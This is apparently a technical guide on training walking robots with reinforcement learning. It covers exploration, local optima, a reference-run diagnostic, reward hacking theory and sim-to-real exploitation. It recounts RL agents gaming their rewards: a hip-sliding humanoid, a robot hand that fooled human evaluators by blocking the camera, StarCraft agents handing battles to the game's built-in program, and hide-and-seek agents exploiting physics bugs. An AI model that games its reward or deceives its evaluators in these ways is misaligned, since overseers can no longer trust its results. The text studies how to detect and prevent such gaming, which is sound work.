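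If the robot should keep walking after the time limit, the program should add the critic's prediction for the last state to the target, as it does at all other steps. This way, a simulated hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant gains from this change, particularly on the half-cheetah and the four-legged "ant", which reach the time limit more easily.

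If the task ends at the time limit, the policy needs the remaining time as an input. Its behaviour may then be odd but correct. Pardo and colleagues' hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because falling no longer reduced its total reward.

### Smoothing favours broad optima

ES maximises the average return of a cloud of perturbed policies, but the engineer normally uses only the policy at the centre, which can score much worse than that average. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed this in a two-parameter test where the score formed a hill with a hole at its peak. With σ = 0.16, ES placed the centre of the cloud in the hole, where the score was lowest, because much of the cloud then lay on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole. In another test, the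 score rose along a ridge that kept narrowing, and ES with σ = 0.12 stopped well before the highest part.

The same thing can happen with gaits. Suppose a precise gait earns 1,200 if one parameter is within 0.1 of its best value, and a tolerant gait earns 1,000 if the parameter is within 0.5. Outside these ranges the robot falls and earns 100. The two gaits are far apart, so no perturbation turns one into the other.

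| Quantity the search maximises | Precise gait | Tolerant gait |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, σ = 0.02 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Average return, σ = 0.2 | 521 | 989 |
| Exponentially weighted return, σ = 0.2, λ = 100 | 1,104 | 999 |

The last row uses the kind of smoothing behind MPPI, λ log E[exp(F/λ)], which gives high returns much more weight. Jordana and colleagues plot a similar comparison for a cost function with one narrow global minimum and one wide local minimum. Averaging made the two minima look about equally good, while the exponential version widened the global minimum so much that it almost absorbed the local one. They also note that exponential weighting resembles risk-seeking control. If returns vary by luck, it can favour a risky gait over a steady one.

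A preference for broad optima can be useful, since a gait that works only at one exact setting is probably a poor choice for a real robot. Lehman and colleagues compared humanoid policies that all scored about 6,000, with ten training runs per method. After random changes to the weights, the ES policies kept significantly more of their score than those from TRPO or a genetic algorithm. It is an open question whether they would also cope better with a slippery floor.

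Large perturbations also help ES cross gaps, regions where every policy scores zero. In a further two-parameter test, ES crossed a gap when there were higher rewards beyond it, but stayed where it was when there was no reward beyond it. Ordinary gradient ascent with momentum crossed the gap in both cases.

However, two-parameter tests may be a poor guide to large networks. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that evolution strategies and finite differences become more similar as the number of parameters grows. The humanoid networks had about 167,000 weights, so their robustness is evidence about large policies, but smoothing may not fully explain it.

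### Why standing still is a local optimum

Even an optimiser with exactly the right objective can get stuck. Here are some behaviours between standing and walking, under the original reward with no discount:

| Behaviour | Effort | Reward per step | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.02 | 0.498 | 1,000 | 498 |
| Creeps at 0.1 metres per second | 0.05 | 0.489 | 1,000 | 489 |
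| Steps at 0.3, then falls | 0.15 | 0.491 | 300 | 147 |
| Lurches at 0.5, then falls | 0.30 | 0.568 | 100 | 57 |
| Walks at 0.8, then falls | 0.30 | 1.052 | 600 | 631 |
| Walks at 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Creeping scores less than standing even though the robot never falls, because the penalty for the extra effort exceeds the reward for the extra speed. Between creeping and walking, falls lower the return much more. The return passes 498 again only once the robot can walk at 0.8 metres per second for 474 steps. A search that starts from standing and accepts only small changes that raise the return will therefore keep the robot standing.

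### When exploration doesn't reach the reward

RL usually adds independent noise to each action, and this noise mostly cancels out over time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radian and the robot receives 50 commands a second, the average shift of a joint over half a second has a standard deviation of only 0.02 radian. An average shift of at least 0.1 radian in a chosen direction would occur in about one of every 3.5 million half-second periods.

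Noise that drifts slowly from step to step produces longer movements. In *How does the type of exploration-noise affect returns and exploration*, Hollenstein, Saveriano and colleagues (2021) compared independent Gaussian noise with drifting noise on standard control tasks. For purely random policies, the choice of noise strongly affected both the returns and how widely the robot explored.

Noise alone is also poor at finding rewards that need a sequence of correct decisions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) argues that exploration should take later opportunities to learn into account. An action may bring no reward or information by itself but still be worth taking because it leads to a state where there is something to learn. For instance, shifting weight onto one leg leads to a reward only if the other leg then takes a step.

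*Curious Explorer* (2021) tests this with a chain of crossroads and traps, where the reward is sparse. If a random policy chose correctly half the time, it would get through 5 crossroads once in 32 attempts, but through 20 only about once in a million. The paper's remedy is to start some episodes from states that an exploring policy has already reached. Over ten runs, this didn't seem to help on the short chain, but it greatly improved TRPO on the long one. A simple policy gradient got no reward on the long chain, with or without the new starting states.

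The shortfall may come from a bug in the code rather than from the algorithm, so the code is worth checking first. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) lists missing exploration as a distinct type of bug, along with exploration rates that are badly chosen or decay at the wrong speed.

### Good rollouts that the policy doesn't learn from

Sometimes the robot behaves well by chance during training, but the policy fails to reproduce that behaviour. Berseth (2025) measures this in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* by comparing the policy's average return with the returns of the best 5% of episodes generated during training. A large gap suggests that the policy is not learning from its best experience, while a small one suggests that exploration is the bottleneck.

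On difficult tasks, mostly video games, the best experience the agent gathered was two to three times as good as the policy it learned. On the half-cheetah there was little difference. More training didn't close the gap, and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised returns but widened the gap. Each experiment used four seeds.

The gap between a policy's average and its best rollouts can reflect luck rather than skill. Suppose the walking robot completes the walk in 3 rollouts out of 10, depending on its starting pose, and otherwise falls after earning 120. Its average is 444 and its best 5% earn 1,200, which is 2.7 times as much, but the good rollouts may have had easy starts. Berseth partly answers this objection with deterministic games, where replaying the best sequence of actions always gives the same score. The gap remained in these games, although in one of them the policy came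 close to its best 5% once the exploration noise was turned off.

### What the policy cannot see or express

An optimiser cannot find a behaviour that the policy cannot produce. For example, a robot following a fixed movement primitive cannot take a recovery step, however long the optimiser runs.

Missing inputs have a similar effect. In a small example from Pardo and colleagues, a robot earns nothing while it waits and 1 point when it jumps, but after the jump it loses 1 point per step until the episode ends. The best policy is to jump at the last moment. Without a clock, the robot can't tell which moment is the last, so the best it can do is never jump.

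For the walking robot, the missing input might be forward speed or the grip of the floor. An engineer can test this in simulation by giving the policy the true value and retraining it. If the return rises a lot, the policy needs a better sensor or a memory of past readings.

### Getting a stuck search moving

The easiest remedy is often to run the training again with another seed. Augmented random search succeeds in 20% of runs on the two-legged walker, so 11 independent runs have a 91% chance of at least one success. At a 70% success rate, two runs give the same chance.

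Larger batches help when the problem is noise. The earlier policy that falls in one rollout out of ten has returns with a standard deviation of 324. Detecting a 100-point improvement at two standard errors therefore takes about 84 rollouts of each policy, and detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 8,400. If the search is already at a local optimum, larger batches don't help and can even hurt. Jordana and colleagues warn that with very many samples the updates become almost deterministic and lose the randomness that might have moved the search away from that optimum.

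Starting episodes from varied states lets the robot practise late parts of a task before it has mastered the early ones. A curriculum can order these starting states, for example by beginning near the goal and moving further away. Phasing in penalties, as Seo and colleagues did, is another kind of curriculum. It would remove the small dip between standing and creeping in the table above, but not the larger one caused by falls.

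A demonstration can skip the valley altogether, provided the optimiser learns from its data, as the off-policy methods in *FlashRFCL* did.

Another option is to search with a population of different policies. Sigaud and Stulp describe methods that keep several good candidates instead of one, and others that look for new outcomes, such as a new distance or step height, before they look for high returns. They report that simple genetic algorithms can compete with deep RL given enough computing power, but mostly because the algorithms run well in parallel, so this result is weak evidence that diversity itself got the searches unstuck.

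### The reference-run test

All these remedies are a waste of time if the reward is at fault. Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, describes a test for this, using an autonomous helicopter that flies worse than its human pilot. For a walking robot, it works as follows:

1. Score the learned policy in simulation with the reward exactly as written, without discounting, entropy bonus or exploration noise.
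2. Score a reference run that behaves better, using the same simulator, starting poses and fall test. It can come from a scripted gait, an older controller or a person with a joystick.
3. If the reference scores higher, work on the optimiser. If the learned policy scores at least as high but behaves worse, work on the reward.
4. If the learned policy behaves well in simulation and its score drops only on the robot, work on the simulator.

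Ng (2022) points out in *Machine Learning Yearning* that the reference only has to be better than what the algorithm produced, even if it is not optimal.

A clumsy scripted gait that walks at 0.8 metres per second with an effort of 0.40 receives a reward of 0.952 per step, or 952 in total.

| Learned policy | Its score in simulation | Scripted gait in simulation | Learned policy on the robot | What to fix |
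|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 498 | 952 | 498 | Optimiser |
| Stands still, with the effort term multiplied by four | 438 | −248 | 438 | Reward |
| Walks in simulation but falls on the robot | 1,200 | 952 | 120 | Simulator |

When the optimiser is at fault, scoring both runs again under the training objective narrows down the cause. Suppose training with γ = 0.9 produced the robot that tips forward. The scripted gait beats it 952 to 140 without discounting, but loses 9.5 to 14.0 with discounting. The search found a policy that outscores the gait on the training objective, so the discount factor needs to change. If the reference wins under both objectives, either the search got stuck or the policy cannot produce the reference's behaviour.

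An engineer can tell those two apart by training the network to copy the reference gait and then resuming the original training. If the network can't copy the gait, its inputs or structure may be too limited. If it can and then improves on it, the earlier search was probably stuck. If it can but then gets worse, the updates may be unstable, as in the "downward spiral" on hardware.

A policy that follows several commands can fail for different reasons on each, so it makes sense to run the test separately for walking, turning and standing.

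### When there is no good reference run

For a new robot or an acrobatic movement, there may be no script or operator that can do the task. A reference that scores lower and behaves worse than the learned policy provides no evidence about the optimiser or the reward.

A theoretical ceiling is a poor benchmark because it can be higher than any policy can reach. The walking reward can never exceed 1.5 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the usual estimate of the best return is 1.5/(1 − 0.99) = 150. A perfect walk earns only 120, because the effort of walking reduces the reward. Berseth therefore prefers to compare a policy with the best experience it generated. Other seeds, other algorithms or a slow offline planner can also provide runs for comparison. If any run repeatedly scores higher from the same starting states, the policy has a shortfall. Failing to find such a run does not rule out a shortfall,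 because every search may have missed the same behaviour.

A person with a joystick is an imperfect reference, because they can see an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss and may score higher for that reason. The reward can also be flawed even when the optimiser falls short of it. The scripted gait beats standing still by 454 points, but instead of walking, a stronger optimiser might find the knee shuffle, which earns 1,200 if the fall test allows it.

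## When the policy earns the reward without doing the task

If a learned policy outscores every run that behaves better, the reward is at fault according to the reference-run test. More training on the same reward will probably not help and may make the behaviour worse.

One small change could let the walking robot earn more reward without walking. Suppose the engineer deletes the rule that a fall ends the episode but keeps the code that adds 0.5 at every step. The robot can now drop onto its hips and push itself along the floor. If it slides at 1 metre per second with an effort of 0.1, it earns 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 per step, compared with 1.2 for walking. Over 1,000 steps, sliding earns 1,400 and walking earns 1,200, so a good optimiser should end up with sliding. If the code added the bonus only while the torso was high enough, sliding would earn 900 and walking would be best again.

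### When two reward functions disagree

We can treat what the engineer wants as a second reward function, which nobody has written down. Researchers usually call it the true reward and call the written one a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a pair of reward functions as hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_written(π′) > J_written(π) and J_intended(π′) < J_intended(π)

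The written and intended rewards disagree if some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. A change that leaves either return the same doesn't count. Suppose the intended reward is 1 point for each step on which the robot moves at the right speed on its feet. Changing from the walk to the slide then raises the written return from 1,200 to 1,400 and lowers the intended return from 1,000 to 0.

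Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are allowed. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room:

| Intended reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written reward | Hackable? | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The written reward ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms |
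| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The written reward ranks attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

Leaving a room out of the reward is harmless in the first row and harmful in the second, and it is hard to guess which will happen without checking the combinations. "Unhackable" means only that no improvement in the written reward makes the house dirtier. The robot may still leave the job unfinished, since in the first row a robot that never cleans the kitchen still earns the highest written reward.

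The first row also stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic on half of all days and nothing on the others earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day earns 0.4 under the written reward and 1.4 under the intended one, so the written reward gives the higher score to the worse policy.

### Why almost every simplified reward is hackable

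This happens with nearly every pair of rewards once policies can change smoothly. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Its return is

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which the return rises. Let w and r be the directions of the written and intended rewards, after removing any part that no change of policy can affect, and let θ be the angle between them. Now move the visit counts a small distance along

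v = w/|w| − r/|r|

For each unit of v, the returns change by

written: +|w|(1 − cos θ)

intended: −|r|(1 − cos θ)

Unless θ is zero, a small step in the direction v raises the written return and lowers the intended one, provided there is room to take that step.

Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines for environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all the policies that differ slightly from it in their action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must be either equivalent, meaning both rank all the policies in the same order, or trivial, meaning one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with nearly the best return, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets also contains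 an open set.

A second theorem states that, for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is another reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first but is unhackable with it. The proof gradually turns the first reward towards one that would reverse the ranking of two policies. Just before the reversal the two policies tie, and a tie is allowed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards cannot partially agree.

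The first theorem is more relevant to a robot engineer, because changing a network's weights slightly usually changes its actions slightly. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to robots, whose joint angles are continuous, but continuous states probably don't make a simplified reward safer. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a potential-based bonus is harmless because it keeps the ranking of policies, but dropping a term that matters is not guaranteed to keep that ranking.

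The second theorem applies to a robot that picks from a short list of stored gaits. Ten gaits form only 45 pairs, so a person can rank the gaits and compare the ranking with the gaits' returns under the written reward function.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy that no optimiser would find. Whether a hackable reward is hacked in practice therefore depends on which policies the search reaches.

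### Robots that earned the reward another way

The hip slide has occurred in simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from researchers whose systems surprised them, including one from Batra and colleagues, who worked with a standard simulated humanoid. Its episodes normally end when the torso drops below a set height. They removed that rule and searched for gaits with every possible share of foot contact, including zero, which they had thought unreachable. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

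Their algorithm combined RL with a search for variety, so it searched for unusual gaits as well as high rewards. The result shows that a fast hip slide, which the usual fall rule had hidden, is physically possible in that simulator and that RL can learn it. It doesn't show that ordinary RL would learn it instead of walking.

An evolutionary method had found something similar on a six-legged robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a large collection of gaits that a damaged robot could fall back on. Each gait had 36 parameters, and the program sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, using five levels per foot. The search looked for the fastest gait in each of the 15,625 possible combinations and found gaits for about 13,000. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that the team had assumed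 the combination with no foot contact was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

A policy can also earn reward from human judgments without doing the task. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking human evaluators which of two video clips looked closer to success. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp because the evaluators could not judge depth from a single camera. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to the scene.

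Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one toy brick on another. Success alone was too rare to learn from, so they also rewarded the steps towards it. In the simplest version, the arm earned 0.25 while the first brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 once the bricks were stacked. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But in one early version, the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick instead of grasping it. Presumably flipping it raised that point high enough to earn the reward.

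They also saw arms that picked up the brick but would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. This is mostly an optimisation shortfall, though it looks like a hack. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25, while letting go, earning nothing for 10 steps and then collecting the stacking reward earns 90. The written reward therefore favoured stacking, as the engineer intended, but the arm was stuck at a local optimum.

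These cases come from both families of optimiser. The humanoid, the hand and the brick come from RL, and the six-legged robot comes from a black-box search that used only the score of each gait. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolution strategy found a bug that kept adding points after the first level, and it raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. We would expect both families to produce such cases, because the fault is in what the score rewards rather than in how the optimiser uses it.

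But some odd movements are valid solutions rather than hacks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* classes the elbow walk as valid because the search was for speed without foot contact. The same collection describes small wheeled robots that evolved to reach a light by spinning instead of steering towards it. Spinning was better because it worked at higher motor speeds, was less affected by differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

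### Does stronger optimisation make it worse?

A weak optimiser may never find a way to earn the reward without doing the task, so better algorithms and larger networks could turn a reward that used to work into one that fails. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained policies on them and scored each policy with a separate true reward. Their main measure of optimisation strength was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

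Larger networks mostly earned more of the written reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three kinds:

| Flaw | What it could be for a walking robot | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The effort penalty is too small | 4 | 1 | 1 |
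| Wrong quantity | Speed along the body's own axis replaces speed over the ground | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | The effort term covers only the knees | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the flaws, but measuring the wrong quantity is plausibly worse than setting a weight slightly wrong.

The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road. The policy controls some of the cars, and the goal is short journeys, but the written reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road so that it never merged. This can raise the average speed. If 20 cars would all drive at 20 metres per second after one of them merges, stopping that car and letting the other 19 speed up to 22 raises the average to 20.9, even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

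Changes other than network size also lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, letting the policy set its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the written reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

A careful engineer might have written most of these rewards. In most cases the written and true rewards were positively correlated across rollouts, even for the fully trained policies. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation only for the average-speed reward. A reward can therefore match the task on most ordinary behaviour and still lead a strong optimiser to a policy that does the task badly.

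There are reasons not to read too much into the count of five. None of the environments involves a robot, though the simulated traffic comes closest. The experimenters also chose what counted as the true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further, and the "true" reward fell only because it measured the cost of treatment, including the extra insulin, which many people would not call a failure. In four cases, stronger optimisation did no harm. For example, in a version of the Atari game that rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and scored higher on both measures.

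Stronger optimisation often worsens the results of a flawed reward, but not always. For robots, the abrupt changes in behaviour are more worrying, because steady progress with a small network gives an engineer little warning that a larger one will behave quite differently.

### Where the intended return starts to fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the intended return can rise and then drop. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction through it. Inside the solid, the search can move straight along the written reward, and both returns rise if the angle between the written and intended rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the intended return.

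A simplified walking robot shows this in two dimensions. Let x be the share of steps at the right speed and y the share of steps on the hips, and assume any combination is possible. With an effort of 0.3 on the feet and 0.1 on the hips, and no fall rule, the written reward per step is roughly 0.2 + x + 0.2y. If the engineer wants x − y, the angle between the two rewards is 56 degrees.

| Point in the search | x | y | Written reward | Intended reward |
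|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Reaches the right speed | 1 | 0.36 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| Slides all the time | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 0 |

At first, the search raises the written reward mostly by making the robot move faster, which the engineer also wants. Once x reaches 1, it can raise the reward further only by making the robot slide more. This adds the last 0.13 points of written reward but undoes everything the engineer had gained.

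Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a written reward eventually lowers the intended return. They generated small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. For each one, they drew random pairs of rewards and blended them in different proportions to vary how close the written reward was to the intended one. They then optimised each written reward increasingly hard. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. A drop was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small, and less severe when the discount factor gave little weight to later rewards.

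The 19.3% depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate for robots. The environments were also small enough to optimise a policy without a neural network. The geometry should apply to robots better than the percentage does, because any policy's return is linear in its visit counts.

### Stopping early

If the trouble starts when the search turns a corner, an engineer could stop it there. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for this, which needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the written and intended rewards. Training stops as soon as

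(gain in written return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < |w| sin θ

In the example, |w| is 1.02 and θ is 56 degrees, so the threshold is 0.85. The first stretch gains 1.02 per unit of distance. The second gains only 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the search at the corner, with an intended reward of 0.64 instead of 0.

The rule stops the search before any intended reward within the angle θ can fall. It prevented the drop in all of the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. One reason is that stopping early can only choose among the policies that the search passes through. In the example, a proper walk, with x = 1 and y = 0, has an intended reward of 1, but it was never on the path from the start to the slide.

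It also relies on the angle, which engineers rarely know. If the engineer wrongly believed that the angle was below 11 degrees, the threshold would fall below 0.2 and the robot would go on to slide. Measuring the distance is hard too, because estimating a robot's visit counts takes many rollouts. Most engineers can use a cruder version, which is to save the policy at regular intervals and keep the one that does best on a separate measure of the task.

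### Separate measures and watching the robot

A separate measure is a number that the optimiser is not given. For the walking robot, it could be the distance covered while only the feet touch the ground. The slide earns 1,400 points but scores 0 metres on this measure. Recording the measure in simulation takes almost no extra work, and it is probably the defence to set up first.

The engineer needs to run this test throughout training. The true reward can fall abruptly, so a good result at one network size or stage of training doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. The test also catches only the failures the engineer thought of, so it would catch the knee shuffle but miss a robot that hopped on one leg. And if the engineer uses the measure to choose the best of 50 saved policies, the choice favours policies that score well by chance. Keeping one measure out of that choice gives a more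 reliable check.

Watching rollouts can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. Dharna and colleagues include an account from Jakob Foerster, whose team trained RL agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in program, which was fairly competent, then took over and won the battles for them.

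Watching rollouts can miss a hack, as it did with the robot hand, because that policy had learned to satisfy people watching the video. A second camera angle would have exposed the trick. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a policy slides in one rollout out of 100, someone who watches 20 rollouts has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It makes sense to watch the highest-scoring rollouts as well as random ones, because a hack often scores suspiciously well.

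Pan and colleagues tried to automate the check. They took a small policy that people had judged acceptable and measured how differently a new policy would act in the same situations, treating a large difference as a warning sign. The table shows how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where 50% is no better than chance. The first detector averages the differences, measured by Hellinger distance, over a rollout, and the second takes their range.

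| Task and flaw | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong quantity | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong quantity | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector came close to chance on at least one task, and there were only 10 to 23 policies per task. The detectors are not reliable enough to replace a person. The idea also has a basic problem, because a policy much better than the trusted one will act differently too.

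### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

The same comparison can go into training itself. The program subtracts a penalty for acting differently from a trusted policy, and maximises

reward − β × KL(π, π_trusted)

This is the KL divergence from the derivation of MPPI. For two policies with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation σ, it is the sum over the joints of (difference in mean angle)²/(2σ²).

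Suppose the trusted policy is the walk that earns 1.2 per step, and σ is 0.1 radian. A more efficient walk earns 1.25 and differs by 0.05 radian at each of 12 joints, which gives a divergence of 1.5. The slide earns 1.4 and differs by 0.5 radian at each joint, which gives 150. The table shows what each earns per step after the penalty:

| β | Trusted walk | More efficient walk | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|
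| 0.001 | 1.200 | 1.249 | 1.250 |
| 0.002 | 1.200 | 1.247 | 1.100 |
| 0.1 | 1.200 | 1.100 | −13.600 |

With the smallest penalty, the slide still narrowly scores highest. The largest penalty prevents the slide, but it also prevents the better walk. A wide range of values in between works, because the slide requires such different movements from the walk.

Other hacks may be closer to the trusted policy. A small constant lean changes each command only slightly, but it may tip the robot over within a second. Its penalty is still low, because the penalty measures differences in actions rather than in the outcomes the engineer cares about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites work by Laidlaw and colleagues in which other measures of the difference between policies improved the result.

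PPO's clipping can't replace this penalty, because it only limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. Over thousands of small updates, the policy can still drift far from a trusted one, and the robot can go from walking to sliding.

The method also needs a trusted policy that is already fairly good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that one often isn't available, and their own method instead uses a weaker reference policy to help repair the reward. An older controller or a scripted gait is a reasonable starting point, but a new robot that has never walked may have no policy worth staying close to.

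## When reward earned in simulation is lost on the robot

Optimisation tends to widen the sim-to-real gap. The optimiser compares a huge number of policies and keeps those with the highest simulated scores, but a policy can score highly because it is good or because errors in the simulator raise its score.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an engineer scores several gaits in simulation and picks the best. The gaits' true returns on the robot follow a bell curve around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The simulator's error for each gait is independent, averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 100. On average, the results are:

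| Gaits compared | Best score in simulation | Return of that gait on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,218 | 1,109 |
| 100 | 1,355 | 1,177 |
| 1,000 | 1,458 | 1,229 |

The simulator's reward estimates are accurate on average across gaits, but too high for the gait the search selects, because the search favours gaits whose reward is overestimated. Critics overestimate value for the same reason. In this example, a longer search still finds better gaits, but half of each gain in simulated reward is error.

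The search can even do harm if the simulator models some gaits worse than others. Suppose 50 gaits plant the feet firmly, earn 1,000 on the robot and have simulation errors of about 20 points. Another 50 slide or stamp and earn 900, but their contacts are harder to simulate, so their errors are about 200. The highest simulated score will be about 1,045 among the firm gaits and about 1,350 among the others. The optimiser will almost always pick a sliding or stamping gait, although any firm gait would earn more on the robot.

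### Hide-and-seek players that broke the physics

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used RL to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite.

Dharna and colleagues recount that in early versions the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the hiders' defences. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the game. The seekers also learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent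 apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground.

The fault here is in the simulated physics, since a real ramp would stop at the wall. The reward is sound, unlike in reward hacking, because a hider really is better hidden without a ramp nearby. OpenAI, where the team worked, warns that agents quite often exploit the environment or physics engine in unintended ways. A walking robot might similarly press its foot slightly into a simulated floor that then pushes back too hard.

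### Monsters that stopped firing

Learned dynamics models can be exploited too. In a 2018 experiment retold by Dharna and colleagues, Ha and Schmidhuber trained networks to predict a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. They then used CMA-ES to train a small controller entirely inside the learned model.

In some early rollouts, the controller moved in a way that kept the predicted monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements could make it disappear. These movements exploited errors in the model and did not work in the game.

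Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by raising a temperature setting, which made its predictions more random. The table shows how many steps the controller survived on average, out of a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the learned model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
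| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived about 210 steps in the game. At a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller learned nothing useful. The controller did best at 1.15, where the model was harder than the game. Higher temperatures added more randomness and made the task too hard to learn well.

The same failure occurs with legged robots. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a learned dynamics model predicted that a policy would walk stably, but the policy failed catastrophically in the simulator the model was meant to imitate. Training the model on data from a wider variety of policies brought its predictions close to the simulator's results.

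### Why an imperfect simulator is almost always exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that better modelling can't remove the problem entirely. It defines two models of the physics, such as a simulator and the real world, as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π) and J_real(π′) < J_real(π)

This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair, with two models of the physics in place of two rewards. Similarly, if the allowed policies contain an open set, every pair of models is exploitable unless both rank all the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. As with rewards, considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this. Even a short list of stored gaits, which can be safe with a simplified reward, may not be safe with an imperfect simulator.

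The proof has to be different because a return is linear in the reward but not in the physics, since changing one transition affects everything after it. It relies on the return being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. The models are exploitable if some small change of policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. The proof shows that if no such change exists at any policy, the two models must rank all policies the same way.

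Like the theorem for rewards, this one assumes finitely many states and actions and counts even tiny disagreements. A second result limits how large they can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two models cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

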